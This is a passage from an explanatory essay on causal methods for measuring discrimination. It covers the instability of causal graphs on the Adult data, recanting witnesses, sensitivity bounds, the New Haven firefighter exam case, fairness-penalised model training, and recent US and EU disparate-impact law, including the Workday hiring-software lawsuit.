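The total effect varies by about 4 points, while the effect through proxies varies from zero to almost the whole gap. On the COMPAS data, reversing one arrow in the causal graph turned an effect of 9.6 points against non-White defendants into one of 6.4 points in their favour. The total effect on that data also varied, from 5 to 12.5 points.

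Some of this instability is not a concern, because it comes from absurd graphs in which sex causes age or age causes sex. An analyst who ruled out both arrows would get a narrower range, but she would be relying on her own knowledge rather than on the software.

Small samples can also make noise look like a disagreement between graphs. In the heart-failure study in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, the indirect effect changed sign, but there were only 299 patients, and the effect's standard deviation under the expert's graph was more than 39 points. The change of sign is therefore weak evidence that the graphs disagree. The clearer result is that the software's graph turned all but one of the mediators into confounders.

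A published estimate from a single run can become an assumption in other work. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) repeats the 2.5 and 17.5 points reported by Zhang and colleagues, and ignores the direct effect in its own model of Adult because that effect is "very small".

### Hidden causes of both the mediator and the outcome

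Even with the right mediators and arrows, a breakdown of the gap can be wrong if something unmeasured affects both a mediator and the outcome. Suppose the chance of a high income depends only on health, and is 40% for people in good health and 20% for people in poor health. Half of the men and half of the women are in good health. All the men work full time, but only the healthy women do.

Sex has no effect on income here, since 30% of women and 30% of men have a high income. But among people who work full time, 40% of women and 30% of men have a high income. An analyst who has no data on health and treats full-time work as the mediator will estimate a direct effect of 10 points in women's favour. Since the direct and indirect effects must add up to zero, she will also estimate an indirect effect of 10 points against women. Both estimates are wrong, although the total effect of zero is correct.

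Nabi and Shpitser include a graph of this kind among their examples of direct effects that nobody can calculate from the data. Hidden causes are likely in the Adult dataset. Poor health, caring for a relative or living in a town with few jobs could each affect both a person's working hours and pay, and Adult records none of them.

### Routes that no amount of data can separate

As with income and postcode in the loan graph, a path-specific effect can be impossible to calculate even when every relevant variable is in the data. Suppose an auditor accepts that marriage may affect income by changing how many hours people work, but objects to any other effect of marriage on income. She has to separate two routes:

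- sex → marital status → income
- sex → marital status → hours → income

Both routes pass through marital status. To measure the first alone, an analyst must imagine a man whose income responds to the marital status he would have had as a woman, while his hours respond to the one he has as a man, so he may have to be both single and married. Researchers call marital status a "recanting witness" here because it must take different values on the two routes. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved that, in a graph without hidden variables, an analyst can calculate a path-specific effect if and only if there is no such witness, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains.

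An invented example shows why the data can't settle the matter. Half of the men and half of the women are married. Among married people, 80% work long hours, compared with 20% of single people. Of the married people who work long hours, 60% have a high income, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 36% have a high income.

Perhaps nobody's marital status would have been different had they been of the other sex. Then the first route carries no effect at all. But perhaps everybody's would have been the opposite. In that case:

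1. Men who are married would have been single as women, so 20% of them would have a high income.
2. Men who are single would have been married as women, but they keep a single man's hours. Only 20% of them work long hours, so 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% would have a high income.
3. The average is 24%, so the first route carries an effect of −12 points.

The census records would be identical in both worlds, because each person appears in them with only one sex and one marital status.

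The direct effect never has this problem, because no variable lies on the direct route. For indirect discrimination, Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the links into the decision that create the problem, even though nobody can measure the effect being removed. Nabi and Shpitser call this ad hoc, and argue that "failure today and a better method tomorrow is preferable to an improper correction". Removing the links might be sensible for a bank that is rewriting its lending rule, but a court couldn't use it to work out how much harm the old rule did.

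Researchers can get an answer by making stronger assumptions about how the data arose. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that the effects on either side of a recanting witness require such assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses the harder case where the witness is unmeasured.

### The parts depend on the starting point

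The twelve-applicant example in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues shows that a split can be ambiguous even when the analyst knows everything. The table gives the number of applicants the employer would hire under each combination.

| Employer treats all applicants as | Education and hobbies are those they would have as | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 9 |
| Women | Men | 8 |
| Men | Women | 9 |
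| Women | Women | 7 |

Starting from men, the direct effect of being a woman is 8 − 9 = −1 job in twelve, and the indirect effect is 9 − 9 = 0. They add up to −1 job in twelve, but the total effect is −2. As at the warehouse, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect measured in reverse. Starting from women, the indirect effect is 8 − 7 = 1 job in twelve, and −1 − 1 = −2.

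The survey's text gives nine hires for the third row, but the column in its table adds up to ten. With ten, the indirect effect would be +1/12 and would exactly cancel the direct effect, even though women lose two jobs.

An analyst who started from women would get a direct effect of −2/12 instead of −1/12. Mahajan deals with this by averaging the two directions, which here would give a direct effect of −1.5/12 and an indirect effect of −0.5/12. These add up to the total, but averaging simply divides the missing job equally between the two effects.

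Zhang and colleagues measure effects on Adult from women to men, the 2026 paper measures them from men to women, and Mahajan takes an average. This difference may explain some of their disagreement, but probably not much, since the direct effect changes so sharply when marital status is added to the graph.

### The total effect needs fewer assumptions

To estimate the total effect, an analyst has to assume that the data contain every confounder of sex and income. She also has to assume that setting a person's sex would have the same consequences as having that sex in the ordinary way. According to Nabi and Shpitser, splitting the total requires at least three more assumptions:

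- Nothing unmeasured affects both sex and the mediator.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and income.
- Among people with the same confounders, the mediator a person would have as one sex is unrelated to the income she would have as the other sex with any given mediator.

No experiment can check the last assumption, since it concerns the same person as both sexes at once.

Sex is a favourable case for estimating the total effect. Nabi and Shpitser point out that sex is assigned more or less at random at conception, so nothing in a person's life can confound it, and the total effect equals the raw gap. Estimates based on this assumption agree quite well. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) estimates a total effect of 19.4 points in the Adult dataset, close to the raw gap of 19.

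The exceptions come from graphs that break the rule. In the second analysis of the 2026 paper, the total effect is 0.5 points and the spurious part is 16.8 points, almost all of it from "relationship". *Bias in OLAP Queries* estimates a total effect of less than 2 points, which suggests that its software also treated something like marital status as a confounder. Treating these variables as confounders implies that a person's household helps determine their sex.

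The 0.5 is also questionable because adjusting for "relationship" requires comparing male husbands with female husbands, and the dataset contains almost no female husbands. Where there are no records, the software in the 2026 paper applies a smoothing rule that assigns a 50% chance of a high income. Smoothing may also be why the paper's raw gap fell from about 19 points in the first analysis to 17.4 in the second, even though computing it only requires counting.

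An auditor therefore needs much weaker assumptions to defend a total effect of 19 points than to defend any of the splits. Sometimes the total effect is all she needs. Chiappa and Gillam object to the effect of sex through marital status as well as to the direct effect, and so do Nabi and Shpitser, so the dispute over how to divide the two hardly affects them. Nabi and Shpitser estimate that being a man more than triples the odds of a high income through those two routes combined. Men's odds in the raw figures are about 3.5 times women's, so these routes seem to account for nearly the whole gap.

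The advantage is smaller for race, where analysts disagree about whether family wealth is a confounder or a mediator. It also doesn't correct bad data. If the dataset leaves out wives without paid work, or records household income as personal income, the 19-point figure is wrong too. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) studied the most common comparisons between groups on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could make them unreliable.

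### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the data can't determine an effect, an analyst can report every value that fits the data. In the example with the two routes through marital status, the effect must lie between −12 points and zero, whatever proportion of people would have changed their marital status. This rules out any benefit to women along that route. *PC-Fairness* (2019) provides a general method for finding such limits, which are tighter than those from earlier methods. But the limits can be too wide to help, as they were for age in the COMPAS scores and for the effect through proxies on Adult, which could be anywhere from −0.3 to 18.4 points.

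Sensitivity analysis asks instead how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the health example, the false direct effect is the product of two numbers:

error = (difference in the share with good health, among women and men who work full time) × (effect of good health on income)

This gives (100% − 50%) × 20 points = 10 points. By the same arithmetic, an unrecorded trait could account for all 16 points of the direct effect in the first 2026 analysis of Adult if it were 40 percentage points more common among men than among women with the same education and hours, and raised the chance of a high income by 40 points. A weaker trait could account for the 2.5 points of Zhang and colleagues, since it would only need to be 25 points more common among men and raise the chance by 10 points.

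The data don't contain either number, as *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) points out, so the analyst has to judge what is plausible. She can compare the hidden trait with variables she has measured. This comparison casts doubt on the 16 points, because adding marital status to the graph removes nearly all of them.

Zanna and colleagues propose that analysts attach a record to each claim, listing the graphs they tried and stating whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. The record would also help analysts avoid overstating their results. For example, GES found no route from race to income in the Adult data, but this result comes from one algorithm and one set of variables, so an auditor should not report it as evidence that race has no effect on income.

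## New Haven firefighter promotions: what follows from forcing a gap to zero

An employer or a programmer can also use the total effect as a target, changing a decision until the gap disappears. New Haven, Connecticut, did something close to this in 2004, when it threw out the results of two promotion exams because of a racial gap in the pass rates.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 118 firefighters took the exams for lieutenant and captain in late 2003. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to write the exams. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and took the written questions from manuals approved by the fire chief. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%.

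| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

The city charter required the city to fill each vacancy with one of the three highest scorers, so passing did not guarantee promotion. The ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were all White. Seven White and two Hispanic firefighters were eligible for the seven captain posts. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city discarded the results, and White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued.

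The Supreme Court ruled for those firefighters by five votes to four. It held that the city had committed disparate treatment, which an employer may do only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates of the minority groups were between 34% and 59% of the White rate, far below the four-fifths guideline, but the majority held that a gap is only the first step in proving disparate impact. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. The majority found no strong evidence of either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the dissenters, thought the city had good cause to doubt that the exams picked the best officers.

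### Why a zero total needs a counterweight

The exam score is a mediator between race and promotion. The pass mark was the same for everyone, so race had no direct effect on passing, and the gap ran entirely through the scores. If there were no confounders, the gap in pass rates was also the total effect. To bring the total to zero for Black lieutenant candidates while keeping the exam, the city would have needed a direct advantage, a, such that:

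a + (31.6 − 58.1) = 0, so a = +26.5 points

Forcing the gap to zero means passing 11 of the 19 Black candidates instead of six. Five Black candidates with failing scores would have passed, while White candidates with the same scores failed. The care agency's penalty on women cancelled out their better qualifications in the same way, but here the employer would be helping the group that does worse on the mediator.

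The other way to bring the gap to zero after the exam is to not use the results. The city did that, and the gap in promotions from the list disappeared because nobody was promoted from it. The nine Black and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the lieutenant exam also lost their places on the list, and the department lost the tool it used to choose officers.

The city's lawyers suggested milder changes. If the written exam had counted for 30% instead of 60%, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The lawyers said that rounding scores to whole numbers and treating ties as one rank would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the open lieutenant and captain posts. The Court found no evidence that the 30% weighting was equally valid. It also held that rounding the scores after seeing them, in order to raise minority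 candidates' ranks, would break the ban on adjusting employment test scores by race. Before anyone takes a test, an employer may still consider how to design it to give all races a fair opportunity. In the causal graph, changing what the test measures or how much it counts weakens the indirect route from race to promotion without adding a direct one.

The ruling also shows a limit of the causal measures. If every candidate had been White, or every candidate Black, there would have been no racial gap and the city would have used the results. The total effect compares these two cases, so race had no total effect on the decision to discard the results, and no direct effect either. Yet the Court found disparate treatment, because the city acted on the racial pattern of the scores. A standard causal graph describes one candidate at a time and has no variable for that pattern.

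### How far may the counterweight go?

Zhang and Bareinboim offer a rule for the size of a direct advantage. Suppose an employer has closed every route that it can't justify, and a gap R remains. If it then gives the disadvantaged group a direct advantage d, the gap becomes |R − d|, and there are three possibilities:

- If d is below zero, the employer is penalising the disadvantaged group and the gap grows.
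- If d is between zero and R, the gap shrinks.
- If d is above R, the gap reverses, and members of the other group do worse both in how the employer treats them and in the result.

They call a policy "narrowly tailored" only if d falls between zero and R. For the Black lieutenant candidates, R is 26.5 points. A 10-point advantage would leave a gap of 16.5 points, and a 40-point advantage would put White candidates 13.5 points behind.

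Zhang and Bareinboim also consider a policymaker who can change the indirect and spurious routes at the same time. The condition is then much looser, requiring only that the gap be no wider than before. If coaching cut R from 26.5 points to 10, a direct advantage of 36.5 points for Black candidates would still satisfy it, although White candidates would then be as far behind as Black candidates had been.

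Even the stricter rule depends only on the difference between groups. Any advantage above zero means that some candidates pass with scores that would fail someone of another race. The rule also lets an employer offset a gap that it could fully justify, since R is what remains after the unjustified routes are closed. In constitutional law, a court judging whether a policy is narrowly tailored also asks whether a race-neutral alternative could have achieved the same end. Zhang and Bareinboim give college admissions as an example of a setting for such a policy, but the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious selection there in 2023.

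### Training a program to have no total effect

A programmer can build the target into the training of a model. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, train a model to minimise

average prediction error + λ × |P(ŷ | do(a)) − P(ŷ | do(a′))|

where ŷ is the prediction, and a and a′ are two values of the protected attribute. The part after λ is the size of the attribute's total effect on the prediction, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it. The programmer can also name admissible variables, such as strength for a construction job, and hold them fixed so that their influence doesn't count. In the main experiments, Zuo and colleagues named none, so the target was the total effect itself.

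They compared the penalised model with one that used every variable, one that left out only the protected attribute, and one that used only variables the attribute could not have influenced. In simulated data and in the mathematics grades of 395 students, where sex was the protected attribute, the first two comparison models predicted best, but the attribute had the largest effect on their predictions. It had almost no effect on the third model's predictions, but these were much less accurate. The penalised model fell between these extremes, depending on λ, and in the simulations some values of λ came close to the best results for both accuracy and the attribute's effect. In data on 32,581 borrowers, with age as the attribute, the third model could not be built because no variable was certain to be free of age's influence.

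The penalty does not restrict how the model brings the gap to zero. Because the model receives the protected attribute as an input, it can keep its full weight on a mediator and add a direct bonus, as in the New Haven calculation. This often sacrifices the least accuracy, because it preserves the ranking within each group. If the programmer withholds the attribute, the model has to put less weight on the mediators or use other variables as proxies for the attribute.

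Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, found both kinds of behaviour in existing fairness methods. These methods aim for equal selection rates or equal error rates rather than zero total effect, but equal selection rates and zero total effect are the same target when there is no confounder. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a single relevant variable that was correlated with the protected attribute, and there was no discrimination to correct. Two methods, one that gives some training examples more weight and one that adjusts the finished predictions, used the protected attribute anyway, which Grabowicz and colleagues call reverse discrimination. A family of methods that add a fairness constraint during training relied instead on a second variable, which was correlated with the attribute but had no influence on the outcome.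 They relied on it more when that correlation was stronger.

Deleting the protected attribute can lead a model to use a proxy for it. In an invented example, some loan clerks charge people more because of their race. A program trained on their decisions without seeing race will learn to use postcode instead, to a degree that depends on how closely postcode tracks race. To avoid this, Grabowicz and colleagues train a model that includes race, compute its prediction for each applicant under every race, and average the predictions. This removes the direct effect of race and keeps the weight on postcode the same as in the model that includes race. It also leaves every indirect effect in place, so if discrimination lowered an applicant's salary, the bank has to correct the salary first.

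Grabowicz and colleagues' results on real data are harder to interpret. On the COMPAS, German Credit and Adult data, most of the existing methods had smaller gaps than the averaging method, although they used the protected attribute or changed the weight on variables correlated with it. Grabowicz and colleagues treat such changes as a sign of induced discrimination. But their definition applies only where the original decisions were free of discrimination, and nobody knows whether that is true of these datasets. A method that puts less weight on prior offences may be correcting for unequal policing. The simulation is stronger evidence because the researchers knew how the outcome had arisen.

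### Does counterfactual fairness cost too much?

Counterfactual fairness, the rule that changing a person's race must not change the decision, applies a similar target to individuals. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022), Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler and colleagues prove that when colleges follow such rules in admissions, there is almost always another policy that would be better in the eyes of everyone who values academic preparation and diversity, or values one and is neutral about the other. Under one prominent definition of fairness, a college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their grades.

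The rule requires that applicants with the academic record that gives the best chance of admission would, on average, have had the same chance as members of another race. Since no record offers a better chance, every record they might have had as members of that race must offer the same one. If any record could have turned into any other, all records must carry the same chance, which makes admission a lottery.

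The last condition is the weak point. Suppose being Black lowers an applicant's test score by exactly 10 points, because of worse schools. A Black applicant with 60 has only one counterpart, a White applicant with 70. A college can treat these two alike and still prefer both to a Black applicant with 50. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017, built predictors on this principle, using the part of a person's record that race and sex did not account for. When they predicted the first-year grades of American law students, the two fair versions were less accurate but far from a lottery, with typical errors of 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.87 when race and sex were included.

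A defender of the rule can also object to judging a policy by the class it admits, as Nilforoshan and colleagues do. Someone who thinks race should never change an applicant's chances may accept a less prepared or less diverse class to keep to that principle. This reply works for those who value the rule for its own sake, but it doesn't help a college that adopted the rule because it expected more Black students.

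The assumption needed to defend the rule creates a legal difficulty. To match a 60 with a 70, the college has to add points according to race. An American employer who did the same with a promotion exam would be adjusting scores by race, and the Supreme Court noted that Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids this.

### Which routes the law counts now

Title VII still covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A disparate-impact case has three stages, as the Court described them:

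1. The employee shows a significant gap between groups.
2. The employer defends the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If that defence succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused an available alternative with a smaller gap.

The initial gap is a raw gap, so nobody has to estimate a total effect. Whether a mediator is an explaining variable then depends on business necessity.

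Federal enforcement has changed much more than the statute. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring their own disparate impact suits against employers.

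The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks' lending for disparate impact in July 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began the process of removing disparate impact from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with a proposal that November. The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The lender that used postcodes could therefore still face a private lawsuit over its mortgages.

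Illinois, by contrast, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from blaming AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish the ratio between groups' selection rates, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for violations. That ratio is another form of the raw gap, and the city sets no limit on it.

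The European Union still bans indirect discrimination, which its 2000 directive on race defines as a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive covers goods and services as well as jobs, so it applies to loans. It also permits positive action to make up for disadvantage. In cases about sex, the European Court of Justice has let employers prefer women over equally qualified men if the preference isn't automatic, but not over clearly better qualified men. A bonus of 26.5 points would be hard to defend on that basis.

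### The lawsuit over Workday's hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* will test how much of this applies to software companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday's platform rejected him more than 100 times. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The EEOC backed Mobley at that stage, but a year later the president told it to give up the disparate-impact theory.

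In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination laws don't protect applicants outside the state, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers a claim about a direct effect, but a gap in someone's work history is not a protected trait, and the dispute is over whether it is a fair qualification.

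The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim over age, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that:

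- it made none of the hiring decisions
- employers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves
- there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined
- the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a causal argument, since a feature that makes no difference can't have harmed anyone, but it is weak as it stands. Most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI, and we can't tell from a list of rejections whether the rate rose for older people. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers, for similar jobs,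 which requires data on age. Workday has its own bias-testing data, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it.

### The same total effect, lawful and unlawful

Suppose four employers screen applicants with software. At three of them, being Black lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 15 percentage points, and at the fourth it makes no difference overall.

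| How the software works | Total effect | Private lawsuit under Title VII | EEOC | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks Black applicants down | −15 points | Unlawful | Can act | Unlawful |
| Requires a diploma that the job doesn't need | −15 points | Unlawful | Under orders not to pursue it | Unlawful |
| Requires a licence that the job needs, with no better alternative | −15 points | Lawful | No case | Lawful |
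| Requires the same licence but adds 15 points for Black applicants | 0 | Unlawful | Can act | Unlawful unless it fits the narrow rules on positive action |

The entries assume that the applicant can prove how the software works, which is what the women suing the hypothetical university over its 14-point gap found difficult. An EEOC lawyer would once have pursued the diploma requirement, so how the requirement is treated now depends on who brings the case as well as on the country.

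The law differs even more for credit. If a lender in France refuses car loans in districts where mostly ethnic minorities live, it has to show that the rule is appropriate and necessary. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover car loans, so a refused borrower would have to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that law covers disparate impact.
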